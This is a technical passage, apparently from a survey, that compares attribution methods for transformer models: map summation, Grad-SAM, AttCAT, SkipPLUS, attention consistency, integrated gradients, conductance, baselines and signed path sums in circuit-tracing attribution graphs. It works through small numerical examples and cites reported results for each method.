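The term $\bar{A}_1$ contains the paths on which information moves between positions only in the first layer, $\bar{A}_2$ contains those on which it moves only in the second, and the last term contains those on which it moves in both. Map summation keeps only $\bar{A}_1 + \bar{A}_2$, so it counts only paths with a single attention step.

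Adding up one map per layer omits little when gradient weighting has made the maps small. It omits much more with raw attention weights, whose rows sum to one. In that case, the 12 single maps of a twelve-layer model make up only 0.3% of everything beyond the identity.

The maps of the worked network already include the residual connections, so we can add them as they are. The lower map has three rows and none of them belongs to o, so we take the average of each column:

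| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper map | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Lower map, column average | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| Map summation | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| Rollout | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.46 |

A now ties with C for first place. Node m1 sits at A's position, so all of o's attention to m1 counts towards A, even though half of m1 came from B and C. A contributes nothing to o in the two-dimensional version of the network, but it still ties for first because the maps are the same.

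The column average introduces a second error by giving all three middle nodes equal importance, although o attends to m1 three times as much as to either of the others. Gradients can correct this error but not the first one.

### A position as a stand-in for its token

Summing the maps assumes that each position still represents its own token in every layer. *AttCAT* (Qiang, Pan and colleagues, 2022) explicitly treats output positions as corresponding one to one with the input tokens, on the grounds that the residual connection adds the results of attention to what a position already holds.

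Measurements by Brunner and colleagues partly support this assumption. In BERT's higher layers, a position's own token was usually still the largest single contributor, but most of the content came from other tokens. A position's number therefore usually identifies the token that contributes most to it, but is a poor guide to the size of that contribution.

Barkan, Hauon and colleagues (2021), in *Grad-SAM*, apply the rule to attention weights. With $L$ layers, $M$ heads and $N$ tokens, the attribution of token j is

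$$r_j = \frac{1}{LMN} \sum_{l} \sum_{h} \sum_{i} a^{lh}_{ij} \left(\frac{\partial y}{\partial a^{lh}_{ij}}\right)^{+},$$

where $a^{lh}_{ij}$ is the weight that position i gives to position j in head h of layer l, $y$ is the model's score for a class, and the plus sign sets negative gradients to zero. The gradient measures how much the output would respond to a change in that weight, through all the layers above. Grad-SAM can therefore add up what every position reads without treating them all as equally important to the output. The assumption about positions is needed only for the layers below, where the method takes position j to hold token j.

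Barkan and colleagues remove the negative gradients because BERT has many near-zero attention weights with negative gradients, whose total would outweigh the few large positive terms. They tested this by masking all but the top-ranked 30% of tokens in IMDB film reviews. BERT's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, was 0.957 on the full text, 0.949 with Grad-SAM's selection and 0.743 when they left the negative gradients in. Selecting tokens by summed raw attention weights gave 0.837. All three selections add up the layer maps in the same way, so the differences come from the maps themselves.

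AttCAT instead multiplies the representation at each position in each layer by the gradient of the output with respect to it, and then by the attention that the position receives. The scores keep their signs, so AttCAT can show evidence against an answer. On IMDB, removing the words it ranked highest reduced the probability of BERT's prediction by an average of 0.528, compared with 0.331 for rollout. The two methods differ in their layer maps as well as in how they combine them, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the combination rule. *Contrast-CAT* (2025), a later related method, also combines several layers, but first subtracts the activations of a reference text that barely activates the class in question.

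Qiang and colleagues compare adding and multiplying the same layer scores for the sentence "i do not like this movie". Adding the twelve layers gave "not" a score of 0.72 and "like" a score of −0.37 towards the negative label. Multiplying them gave every word a score of about zero, which was inevitable because none of the layer scores exceeded 0.2 in absolute value. The comparison is weak evidence against rollout, because rollout multiplies tables of links between positions, whereas AttCAT produces one number per token in each layer.

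### PLUS and SkipPLUS on image models

Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues (2024), in *SkipPLUS*, turned map summation into a wrapper for other attribution methods. Their first version, PLUS, runs a method $\mathcal{M}$ once from every layer and adds the results:

$$\text{PLUS} = \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} \mathcal{M}(f_l, x_l).$$

Here $f_l$ is the part of the model from layer $l$ upwards, and $x_l$ holds the representations that enter it. For methods that normally multiply their maps, PLUS adds them instead. SkipPLUS starts the sum at the middle layer. Grad-SAM and AttCAT are special cases of PLUS.

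They tested the idea on EVA Large and ViT Base, two vision transformers that classify everyday images, and on a second ViT Base trained to detect abnormal bone X-rays. They used 5,000 images for the first two and 2,000 for the third. They scored each method by deleting patches in order of attribution and by inserting them in that order. For the everyday images, they also measured how well the attribution matched the object's outline.

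The methods designed for text did poorly in their original form, partly because their products shrink to almost nothing, according to Mehri and colleagues. On ViT Base, multiplying ALTI's maps gave attributions that were nearly all zero, and the method did worse than a random ranking, but it was competitive on EVA Large. GlobEnc's scores vanished on EVA Large but not on ViT Base. The gradient-weighted product of Chefer and colleagues, which these papers call GenAtt, did not vanish on any model.

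Small numbers alone cannot explain the failure, because dividing every score by a million leaves the ranking unchanged. Also, when each row of each map sums to one, each row of the product does too. A ranking does suffer when many patches score exactly zero. ALTI sets a link to zero when its vector lies too far from the sum it belongs to, and Mehri and colleagues blame this step for the blank maps on ViT Base. If this step removes nearly all the links from patches to [CLS], the product leaves nearly all the attribution on [CLS] itself. This would be a fault in the layer maps that multiplication makes worse, and it could explain why the result varies so much between models.

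DecompX carries vectors instead of multiplying maps, but it also gave noisy attributions when it started from the first layer. Starting from a later layer helped considerably, and adding up the attributions from several starting layers avoided having to choose one. DecompX with SkipPLUS did best overall, except on the insertion test with EVA Large, where AttCAT did slightly better. Mehri and colleagues also tried every second layer as the starting point and found that either the first or the middle layer was always close to the best choice.

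Dropping the early layers helps even though positions correspond best to their patches in those layers. A map that starts at layer l has two sources of error. It assumes that nothing has moved between positions below l, and it accumulates approximation errors as it traces contributions through the layers above l. Starting at the input eliminates the first error but gives the most of the second, and starting later increases the first while reducing the second.

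The two-dimensional version of the worked network shows the first error alone, because vector decomposition traces it exactly when the attention weights are fixed:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector decomposition from the inputs | 0 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Vector decomposition from the middle nodes | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| PLUS (sum of both) | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| SkipPLUS (middle nodes only) | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

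SkipPLUS ranks A first, although A contributes nothing. In a real model, the equivalent mistake would be to credit patches for information they collected from elsewhere before [CLS] read them. The background patches that Ma and colleagues traced in DINOv2-L collect information this way and pass it to [CLS] in the second half of the network, which SkipPLUS keeps. The sum can also miss a patch that [CLS] reads early, because a map that starts later credits that patch's content to [CLS].

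The deletion test in *SkipPLUS* may under-penalize this mistake. Mehri and colleagues leave deleted patches out of the model's input, partly because the model could still use a blacked-out patch to store intermediate results. Their test therefore removes the patch's position as well as its content, so a method that scores positions may predict the effect of deletion well even if it is wrong about where the content came from.

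### Changing the rule and keeping the maps

Grad-SAM and GenAtt allow a more direct comparison of addition and multiplication because they use the same layer maps. Attention weights are never negative, so removing the negative gradients gives the same map as removing the negative products of weight and gradient. Mehri and colleagues found that replacing GenAtt's product with PLUS or SkipPLUS neither improved nor harmed it on all three vision transformers.

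One likely reason is that the entries of GenAtt's maps are typically small, so multiplying the maps already comes close to adding them. The choice of rule may still matter for maps with larger entries. The original methods also differ in how they read their maps, since Grad-SAM averages over all attending positions and GenAtt reads only the [CLS] row.

Because GenAtt multiplies the maps and Grad-SAM adds them, changing the scale of the gradients can alter GenAtt's ranking of the patches but not Grad-SAM's. If we double the output score, every gradient-weighted map doubles, and so does their sum, but each product of two maps quadruples.

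In a follow-up, *LibraGrad*, three of the same researchers (Mehri, Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) found that summing had a much larger effect. They corrected the gradients by holding the attention weights and the normalization scale fixed, much as relevance propagation does. They then ran deletion tests on ViT-B with four sets of images. Higher average scores below are better, and a random ranking scored 26.9.

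| Method | Use of the layers | Ordinary gradients | Corrected gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | Starts at the input only | 37.0 | 38.1 |
| FullGrad+ | Adds one map per layer | 48.1 | 62.8 |
| AttCAT | Adds one map per layer | 49.4 | 61.8 |
| GenAtt | Multiplies the maps | 53.4 | 55.2 |

With ordinary gradients, the product did better than both sums, but correcting the gradients reversed the order. AttCAT and GenAtt also use different layer maps, so this reversal doesn't isolate the effect of adding the maps rather than multiplying them.

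The first two rows come closer to isolating the effect of summing. FullGrad+ adds up input times gradient from every layer, along with maps for the model's biases. On another model, leaving out the biases changed the deletion scores by less than half a percent, so most of the gap between 38.1 and 62.8 probably comes from the summing. This fits poorly with the theory, because the corrected input-times-gradient score is the one that follows each patch's own content through the model. On seven other models, summing also raised the average score for finding the object's outline from 54.8 to 67.9.

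Layers whose maps have larger values contribute more to the sum. LayerCAM, an earlier method for convolutional image networks, rescales the maps so that all layers contribute more equally. Mehri and colleagues advise against this for vision transformers because it would give the noisy early layers more influence. SkipPLUS leaves the early layers out of the sum, a choice based on tests with image models.

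### Attention consistency

Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, argue that rollout does badly in deep text generators because it adds up every path. Signals from distant tokens weaken on the way, representations grow alike, and attention spreads more thinly over long texts. Summing all the paths therefore accumulates many weak or indistinct signals. Their alternative looks only at the direct links from the latest position to each input token. In each layer it takes the strongest weight that any head gives to token i, here written $a_{l,i}$, and it multiplies these weights across the layers:

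$$C_i = \prod_l \bigl(\alpha\, a_{l,i} + 1 - \alpha\bigr), \qquad \alpha = 0.8.$$

The constant $1 - \alpha$ prevents a single layer with no attention from wiping out a token's score. (While the model generates a response, the method also spreads the attention on earlier generated tokens evenly over the input tokens.)

They tested the method on Llama 3.1-8B with 350 questions about short texts. The first column below measures how well each method ranks the tokens of the correct answer above the others, and the second comes from a deletion test. Higher is better in both. AtMan suppresses attention to individual tokens and measures the effect.

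| | Finding the answer | Deletion test |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.113 | −0.006 |
| Rollout | 0.147 | 0.082 |
| AtMan | 0.315 | 0.055 |
| AttnLRP | 0.565 | 0.323 |
| Attention consistency | 0.601 | 0.315 |

Attention consistency matched AttnLRP while using less memory and time. The first column uses the best moment in each response, which one can identify only by knowing the answer. AtMan produces a single map, so this choice doesn't apply to it. For attention consistency, the best moment came before the model began to write the answer in 97.68% of cases, so the method was not simply matching the answer to its copy in the text.

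Rollout's low scores are consistent with the argument about noise but don't prove it. In a text generator, rollout also shifts attribution towards the first token and assumes too small a share for the residual connection, and either fault could produce such low scores.

Although the formula is a product, it behaves much like map summation. Multiplying the entries for one token gives the same ranking as adding their logarithms, so each layer still contributes one score per position. With α = 0.2, each factor is proportional to $1 + a_{l,i}/4$, whose logarithm is nearly a straight line for weights between zero and one. The ranking is then almost the same as if we had added the strongest weights. Lan and colleagues got 0.599 for finding the answer with this setting, against 0.601 with α = 0.8. When they removed the constant, so that a token needed attention in every layer, the score fell to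 0.546. These results support using direct links, but give little support for requiring consistent attention across layers.

Like map summation, attention consistency also assumes that a position still holds its own token, and it leaves out any token that reaches the output only through other positions. It works well for questions whose answers appear word for word in the text, because the model can attend directly to the words it is about to copy.

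## Integrating along a path from a baseline

Integrated gradients treats the whole model as one function from the input vectors to an output score, whereas rollout, attention flow, vector decomposition and map summation start from what individual layers pass on. Integrated gradients moves the input vectors gradually from a baseline to their actual values and adds up how much each one contributes to the change in the output. Individual layers affect the result only through the gradient, which is the product of all the layers' derivatives at the current point. These include the derivatives of the attention weights, so a token can get credit for changing where another position attends.

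### The integral and completeness

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define the attribution of input i as

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha (x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

Here $F$ is the output score, $x$ is the actual input and $x'$ is the baseline. As $α$ goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input. Each token is represented by a vector, so its attribution is the sum of the attributions of the vector's entries.

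The gradient at the actual input can miss an important feature. The function $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 its gradient is zero, so multiplying the gradient by the input gives x an attribution of zero. Integrating the gradient from a baseline of x = 0 to x = 2 includes the interval where the function rises, so x gets an attribution of 1.

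By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the attributions add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, which is completeness measured as a change from the baseline. In practice, a sum over points on the line approximates the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, although a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. Users can check the approximation by comparing the total with the change in the output.

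The result depends only on the function, not on how a program computes it. For the earlier product of 2, 3 and 4, integrated gradients from a zero baseline assigns 8 to each factor regardless of the order of multiplication, whereas AttnLRP's attributions depend on that order.

### Two steps instead of one

The next example applies the method first to a whole function and then to its two layers separately. Let $y = x_1^2 x_2$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an actual input of (1, 1). On the straight path both inputs equal α, so

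$$\text{IG}_1 = \int_0^1 2\alpha^2\, d\alpha = \tfrac{2}{3}, \qquad \text{IG}_2 = \int_0^1 \alpha^2\, d\alpha = \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

We can split the calculation into two layers. The first computes $h_1 = x_1^2$ and $h_2 = x_2$, and the second computes $y = h_1 h_2$. All of $h_1$ comes from $x_1$ and all of $h_2$ from $x_2$. If we give the hidden values their own straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), they each receive 1/2 in the second layer. Composing the two steps then gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ 1/2 each, although both steps are complete and we computed both integrals exactly.

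The answers differ because the hidden values don't move in a straight line when the inputs do. At point α, $h_1 = \alpha^2$ and $h_2 = \alpha$, so $h_1$ increases mostly near the end of the path, when $h_2$ is already large and each increase in $h_1$ raises the output more. Along this curve, the contribution of $h_1$ is $\int \alpha \cdot 2\alpha\, d\alpha = 2/3$ and that of $h_2$ is $\int \alpha^2\, d\alpha = 1/3$, as in the end-to-end calculation.

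Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, use the chain rule to split the original integral over the neurons of a hidden layer. They call the part that runs from input i through neuron j its conductance:

$$\text{Cond}_{ij} = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}\, \frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

Summing the conductances over all neurons in the layer gives $\text{IG}_i$, while summing them over all inputs gives the total conductance of neuron j. The total conductances in any one hidden layer again sum to $F(x) - F(x')$.

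Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, proved that total conductance is itself a path integral in the hidden layer. On the straight input path, $x_i - x_i'$ is the rate at which input i changes with α. Multiplying it by $\partial h_j / \partial x_i$ and adding over the inputs therefore gives the rate at which the neuron changes, so that

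$$\sum_i \text{Cond}_{ij} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}\, \frac{d h_j}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha.$$

This is integrated gradients applied to the hidden layer, along the path that the hidden values trace as the input moves. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) describes that path as warped by the nonlinear relationship between the input and the hidden layer.

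The equivalence also means that the totals take much less computation. Dhamdhere and colleagues limited one of their tests to 100 images because their implementation scaled poorly. The new formula needs only one gradient calculation at each point on the path, and it multiplies each neuron's gradient by how much that neuron has changed since the previous point. However, it gives only each neuron's total, not each input's share of it.

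Following the right hidden path is necessary for exact composition in general, but it isn't sufficient. For example, let the only hidden value be $h = x_1 + x_2^2$ and the output be $h^2$, with both inputs again going from 0 to 1. Each input contributes 1 to $h$, which ends at 2, so composing the two finished attributions gives each input 2 of the output's 4. The end-to-end integrals give 5/3 and 7/3, because the second input makes most of its contribution to $h$ late on the path, when the output responds more strongly to $h$. Exact composition requires multiplying the layers' derivatives at each point on the path before summing over the points. Conductance does this, but multiplying layer maps made of finished integrals does not.

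The same problem affects DeepLIFT, a method that replaces each nonlinear function's derivative with its average slope between the baseline and the input, then multiplies these slopes through the layers. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, note that the chain rule does not generally hold for average gradients. They nevertheless found that DeepLIFT usually approximated integrated gradients well, except in networks that multiply activations together. Transformers do this in every attention head. In the paper's example, $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) \cdot \text{ReLU}(x_2)$ with a zero baseline, the output at $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1$ is 2. In their formulation, DeepLIFT gives each input 2, for a total of 4, while integrated gradients gives 4/3 and 2/3.

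### Attention weights and the linear case

In the earlier example of an attention weight p = 0.9 and a value v = 2, a straight path from zero attributes half of the output of 1.8 to each factor. If we instead raise p first, the output stays at zero until we raise v, so v gets all the credit. Holding the attention weight fixed gives the same result. If we raise v first, p gets all the credit.

A real attention head's weights can't all start at zero, because the softmax makes them sum to one. Their starting values depend on the baseline input. If the head assigns equal weight to two tokens on that input, a straight path gives the earlier split of 1.4 and 0.4. The equal split comes from starting the weights at zero, which no input could produce. End-to-end integration avoids this problem because every point on its path is a complete run of the model.

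Vector decomposition makes the model linear by fixing these quantities. The gradient of a linear model is the same at every point, so the path between the two endpoints has no effect. With a zero baseline and no biases, integrated gradients gives the same scores as vector decomposition. Ancona and colleagues proved that in a linear model, integrated gradients also agrees with gradient times input, DeepLIFT, basic LRP and the effect of setting one input at a time to zero.

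### Composing attributions inside BERT

The two-step examples raise the question of how large the error is in a real transformer. Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026), in *LIG*, measured it within single layers of BERT-base, using 1,700 sentences from the development set of the Penn Treebank, a collection of grammatically annotated text. For each layer, they calculated three sets of attributions:

1. From the representations entering the layer to the output of each attention head.
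2. From the heads' outputs to the representation leaving the layer. This step covers the feed-forward block, the residual connections and layer normalization.
3. From the representations entering the layer directly to the representation leaving it.

Integrated gradients needs a single number as its output, but each of these steps produces a vector. Suzuki and colleagues therefore attributed the length of the vector's change from its baseline value. They rescaled the attributions to sum to one, multiplied the first two sets and added over the twelve heads:

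$$\hat{c}_{ij} = \sum_{h=1}^{12} c^{\text{att}}_{ijh}\, c^{\text{ff}}_{hj}.$$

This gives the composed share of input token i in output token j. Suzuki and colleagues measured the L2 distance (the square root of the summed squared differences) between the composed shares and the directly calculated ones, then averaged it over all sentences, layers and output tokens.

They tried two main baselines for the representations entering the layer. One sets them all to zero. The other sets them all to the representation of the output token itself, so the path begins with every position holding the same token. Because that token doesn't move, its own share is always zero. In some versions they filled in this missing share using the ratios from a zero-baseline calculation. For the second step, they started the heads' outputs either at zero or at the values they have at the start of the own-token attention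 path ("inherited" below). The three smallest gaps for each whole-layer baseline were:

| Whole-layer baseline | Attention baseline | Baseline for the heads' outputs | Mean L2 gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own token | Own token | Zero | 0.214 |
| Own token | Own token | Inherited | 0.214 |
| Own token | Own token, own share filled in | Zero | 0.239 |
| Zero | Own token, own share filled in | Zero | 0.769 |
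| Zero | Own token, own share filled in | Inherited | 0.770 |
| Zero | Zero | Zero | 0.777 |
| Own token, own share filled in | Own token, own share filled in | Zero | 0.784 |
| Own token, own share filled in | Own token, own share filled in | Inherited | 0.784 |
| Own token, own share filled in | Zero | Zero | 0.791 |

Suzuki and colleagues warn that these values are comparable only between rows with the same whole-layer baseline. That baseline determines both the list being matched and the scale of the distances, so we cannot conclude from 0.214 and 0.769 that the own-token baseline makes attributions compose more than three times as well.

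The residual connection probably explains much of the contrast. In the second step, Suzuki and colleagues move only the heads' outputs and leave the residual connection at its actual value. The composed shares therefore omit the credit for what a token keeps through that connection, while the direct calculation from a zero baseline includes it. This mismatch disappears with the own-token baseline, because the output token's representation does not move and its own share is zero in both lists. Filling in that share brings the gap back up to 0.784.

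Each gap still puts a lower limit on the disagreement under its own baseline. When two lists each sum to one, turning one into the other requires moving a share of the total at least as large as their L2 distance divided by √2. On average, this share is at least 54% for the zero baseline and at least 15% for the own-token baseline. These gaps arise inside a single layer. Suzuki and colleagues did not compose attributions across layers, so their experiment doesn't show how the error grows with depth.

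Part of the gap would remain even if the layer were linear, because the procedure reduces each head's output to a single length. With a zero baseline, the procedure gives A 0.30, B 0.24 and C 0.46 on the two-dimensional version of the worked network. These scores are the same as rollout's, but the direct calculation gives 0, 0.36 and 0.64. The L2 gap between the two sets of scores is 0.37, even though every hidden path is straight.

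Within each group, switching the heads' baseline between zero and the inherited values changed the gap by at most about 0.001. The attention baseline had a larger effect. Suzuki and colleagues list as limitations that they tested only one model and one set of sentences, that straight paths may cross unfamiliar inputs, and that they have no theoretical argument for how they fill in the missing share.

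### Shortcuts through the hidden layers

Researchers who look for circuits, the groups of components that carry out a task inside a model, also apply integrated gradients to hidden layers. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) compares three ways of doing this and calls conductance arguably the most principled. A common shortcut moves the inputs, averages the gradient with respect to a hidden value over the path, and multiplies this average by the hidden value's total change. Another treats the hidden value as if it were an input and gives it its own straight path. For $y = x_1^2 x_2$, they give:

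| | Credit to $h_1$ | Credit to $h_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Average gradient on the input path | 1/2 | 1/3 | 5/6 |
| Own straight path | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

Averaging the gradients leaves a sixth of the output unattributed here, because it weights every point on the path equally even though most of the change in $h_1$ happens near the end. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) interprets this shortcut as an approximation to conductance.

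Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compared the two shortcuts on four language models, using a contrasting prompt instead of a zero baseline. They scored each method by how closely the circuits it found reproduced the full model's behaviour, with zero as the best score. In nine of eleven combinations of model and task, the scores differed by 0.03 or less. In the other two, which tested Llama 3.1 on two sets of school science questions, moving the inputs did better, scoring 0.11 and 0.22 against 0.30 and 0.37 for separate straight paths. But in a small model they trained to contain a known circuit, separate paths identified the circuit's connections better (0.81 against 0.71, where 1 is perfect). These tests concern components, not input tokens, and did not include conductance.

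A path can also move one component while the others stay fixed. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) explains that integrating over a single attention head recovers the exact effect of replacing that head's output, whereas moving all the heads together mixes in their interactions. For $h_1 h_2$ at (1, 1), setting either factor to zero removes the whole output, so the two separate effects add up to 2, although the output can fall by only 1. A joint path divides that 1 between the two factors. This helps explain why conductance need not match tests that remove one component at a time. In an image model, Dhamdhere and colleagues found a correlation of 0.79 between conductance and the effect of removing single filters, compared with 0.92 for gradient times activation, but they say this test artificially favours gradient times activation.

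None of these methods gives a total that can be added over layers. The conductances in each hidden layer already sum to the full change in the output, so adding twelve layers would count that change twelve times. Nguyen (2026), in *IG-Lens*, divides the change among layers by sending one path through the successive representations at a single position, from a baseline to the final layer. At each point he applies only the model's final readout, which turns a representation into the probability of a token. The credit for a layer is the integral over the segment that ends there, and this integral is simply the difference between two probabilities:

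$$\text{IG}_l = f(h_l) - f(h_{l-1}).$$

The credits add up exactly to the change in probability. In Llama 3.2 1B, nearly all of the probability of "capital" in "The capital of Vietnam is Hanoi" was readable by layer 12, which received a credit of 0.96. Layer 14 received −0.08. But the method ignores what a representation contributes through the attention and feed-forward blocks above it, and it does not divide the credit among input tokens. A layer's credit also depends on which other layers are included, because it covers the change since the previous included layer.

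### What the baseline decides

Even in a linear model, where the path doesn't matter, the baseline does. In the two-dimensional network with fixed attention weights, the output is 0.6 times A's first coordinate, plus 0.36 times B's and 0.64 times C's. Suppose the baseline puts the average of the three vectors, (2/3, 1/3), at every position:

| Baseline | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero vectors | 0 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 1 |
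| Average of the inputs | −0.40 | 0.12 | 0.21 | −0.07 |

Setting A's vector to zero would not change the output, but replacing it with the average vector would raise the output by 0.40. Each row is correct for its own comparison. This also applies to vector decomposition, which has no explicit baseline but gives the same scores as a comparison with zero.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that carries no information and gives an output close to zero, such as a black image. For text, they use zero vectors. They acknowledge that a zero vector is not a valid text input, but argue that it is a good baseline because training tends to give unimportant words short vectors. For their translation model, they set every token to zero except the start and end markers.

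An input that equals its baseline always gets an attribution of zero, because $x_i - x_i'$ is zero. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) note in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that black pixels get no credit with a black baseline, even if the model recognises a blackbird by them. The missing own-token share in *LIG* has the same cause. One remedy is to average the attributions over a black and a white baseline, or over many training images. Completeness then holds relative to the average output over the baselines. Sarpong and Commey also list a blurred image and a paraphrase of the sentence as possible baselines. A paraphrase would preserve most of the meaning, so the attributions would explain the effect of the wording more than the effect of the content.

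### Straight paths and unnatural inputs

Two paths with the same endpoints can also give opposite answers. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). On the straight path $x_1$ is always smaller, so it receives the whole output of 1. If we move $x_1$ to its final value first, the output stays at zero until $x_2$ moves, so $x_2$ receives everything. Averaging over both orders, as the Shapley value does, gives half each. Sundararajan and colleagues, whose own method uses the straight path, call the preference between its result and the Shapley value's "somewhat subjective".

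Two inputs should receive equal credit if they play interchangeable roles in the model and have equal values in both the baseline and the actual input. Sundararajan and colleagues favor the straight line because, they argue, no other single path guarantees this. They also claim that only path methods satisfy completeness and three other conditions: attributions depend only on the function, an input the function ignores gets zero, and the attributions of a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of the two models' attributions.

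Lundstrom and colleagues showed that the second claim does not follow from the theorem behind it. That theorem comes from economics and concerns dividing a cost that never falls when demand rises, whereas a neural network's output can fall when an input rises. They restored a version of the result by adding the condition that no input gets a negative score if the function never falls as the inputs move from the baseline towards their actual values. The methods that remain are averages over paths on which no input reverses direction. They also cited a 2021 result by Lerma and Lucas that other single paths satisfy all the original conditions, including equal credit for interchangeable inputs.

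This restored result does not cover conductance, because hidden values can reverse direction. A neuron's value may rise and then fall back to where it started while the input moves steadily. Conductance can still assign the neuron credit for those changes, whereas integrating along a straight path between the neuron's own starting and final values would assign it none.

The main practical objection to the straight line is that it passes through inputs the model was never trained on. A word vector scaled to half its length generally does not correspond to any word, and a half-faded photograph may look unlike any training image, yet the gradients at these points still count towards the attribution. Sundararajan and colleagues raise a similar concern about Shapley values, which require running the model on mixtures of the baseline and the actual input, some of them very unlike the training data.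 The straight path avoids those mixtures but can have the same problem. Checking for completeness does not detect this problem, because the gradients add up to the right total on any smooth path.

*FRInGe* (2026) reviews several alternatives. Guided integrated gradients first moves the features to which the output is least sensitive, which helps it avoid regions with unstable gradients. Blur integrated gradients starts from a heavily blurred image and gradually sharpens it. Another method uses a generative model to keep the path close to realistic data. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (Salek and Enguehard, 2025) instead measures distance by how strongly the model responds to a change and follows the shortest path under that measure. It approximates this path by linking neighbouring data points for smaller models and by sampling for larger ones.

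Attributions are no longer guaranteed to be linear when the path adapts to the model. Two models may have different paths for the same input, so the attributions for the sum of the models need not equal the sum of their separate attributions. A more natural input path also doesn't make layer contributions compose exactly if each hidden layer then gets its own straight path. Conductance composes exactly for any smooth input path, provided that each hidden layer follows the path its activations take as the input changes.

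## Negative contributions and cancellation between paths

Every link in the worked network has been positive so far. In a real model, some components raise the output and others lower it, and one input can feed both. We can see how this affects the composition rules by changing the links from m2 and m3 to o from 0.2 to −0.2 and setting each input to 1. The three middle nodes then each equal 1, and o equals 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.2.

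A contributes 0.30 through its only path. B contributes 0.12 through m1 and −0.06 through each of m2 and m3, which sum to zero. C contributes 0.18 through m1 and −0.14 through each of m2 and m3, for a total of −0.10. Because the network is linear, these sums also show how o would change if an input were set to zero. It would fall by 0.30 without A, stay the same without B, and rise by 0.10 without C.

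### Dropping the signs early or late

Many methods remove the signs at some point, and the result depends on when they do it:

| Treatment | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the signs to the end | 0.30 | 0 | −0.10 | 0.20 |
| Add up the signed paths, then take absolute values | 0.30 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Take the absolute value of each link, then multiply | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
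| Set negative links to zero, then multiply | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.60 |

Rollout on magnitudes ranks C first, although C lowers the output. Methods that measure links by vector length have this problem because a length can't be negative. Setting negative links to zero, as Chefer and colleagues do with their gradient-weighted maps, moves C below A but still treats C as supporting the output. Only the first row, which keeps the signs, adds up to the output. DecompX's class scores are signed in the same way.

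Clipping can also remove positive contributions. Suppose each unit of an input lowers a node by 0.5, and that node has a weight of −0.4 on the output. Each unit of the input then raises the output by 0.20, because it reduces a node that lowers the output. Clipping sets both links to zero, so this contribution is lost.

For ReLU networks, *Playing the network backward* keeps two totals for each unit. One sums the sizes of the paths with an even number of negative weights, and the other sums the sizes of those with an odd number. Their difference is the signed value, and their sum is what we would get from absolute values. In the worked network, B has totals of 0.12 and 0.12, while C has 0.18 and 0.28. B's signed score is 0, the same as that of an input that does nothing, but its two totals show that it has equally strong effects in both directions.

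### Path sums in attribution graphs

The same choice comes up in circuit tracing, on much larger graphs. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built attribution graphs that describe how a language model reached its output on one prompt. They first replaced the model's feed-forward blocks with a trained substitute whose units, called features, are easier to interpret than neurons. The nodes of the graph are the active features, the input tokens, the substitute's errors, and the possible output tokens.

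The edge from node s to node t is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of s and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight that connects them. Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention weights and normalization scales fixed, so a feature's input is simply the sum of its incoming edges. Each edge already combines many paths, because $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the routes from s to t through attention heads and residual connections, with their signs. If two heads carry opposite effects between the same two features, the edge holds only the difference.

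A graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes and remove most of them. At this stage they drop the signs. They take the absolute value of every edge and divide by the total arriving at the same node:

$$\bar{A}_{ts} = \frac{\lvert A_{s \to t} \rvert}{\sum_k \lvert A_{k \to t} \rvert}.$$

Row t of this table says what share of t's input comes from each other node, ignoring signs. The influence of one node on another is an entry of

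$$B = (I - \bar{A})^{-1} - I.$$

This formula adds up paths of every length. An entry of $\bar{A}$ is the strength of a direct edge. An entry of $\bar{A}^2$ multiplies two edges and adds over all the nodes between them, so it covers all two-step paths, and $\bar{A}^3$ covers all three-step paths. *SCAN* (2026), which uses such graphs to choose which parts of a language model to edit, derives total attribution in the same way, one step at a time. To get the closed form, multiply out

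$$(I - \bar{A})(I + \bar{A} + \bar{A}^2 + \dots + \bar{A}^n) = I - \bar{A}^{n+1}.$$

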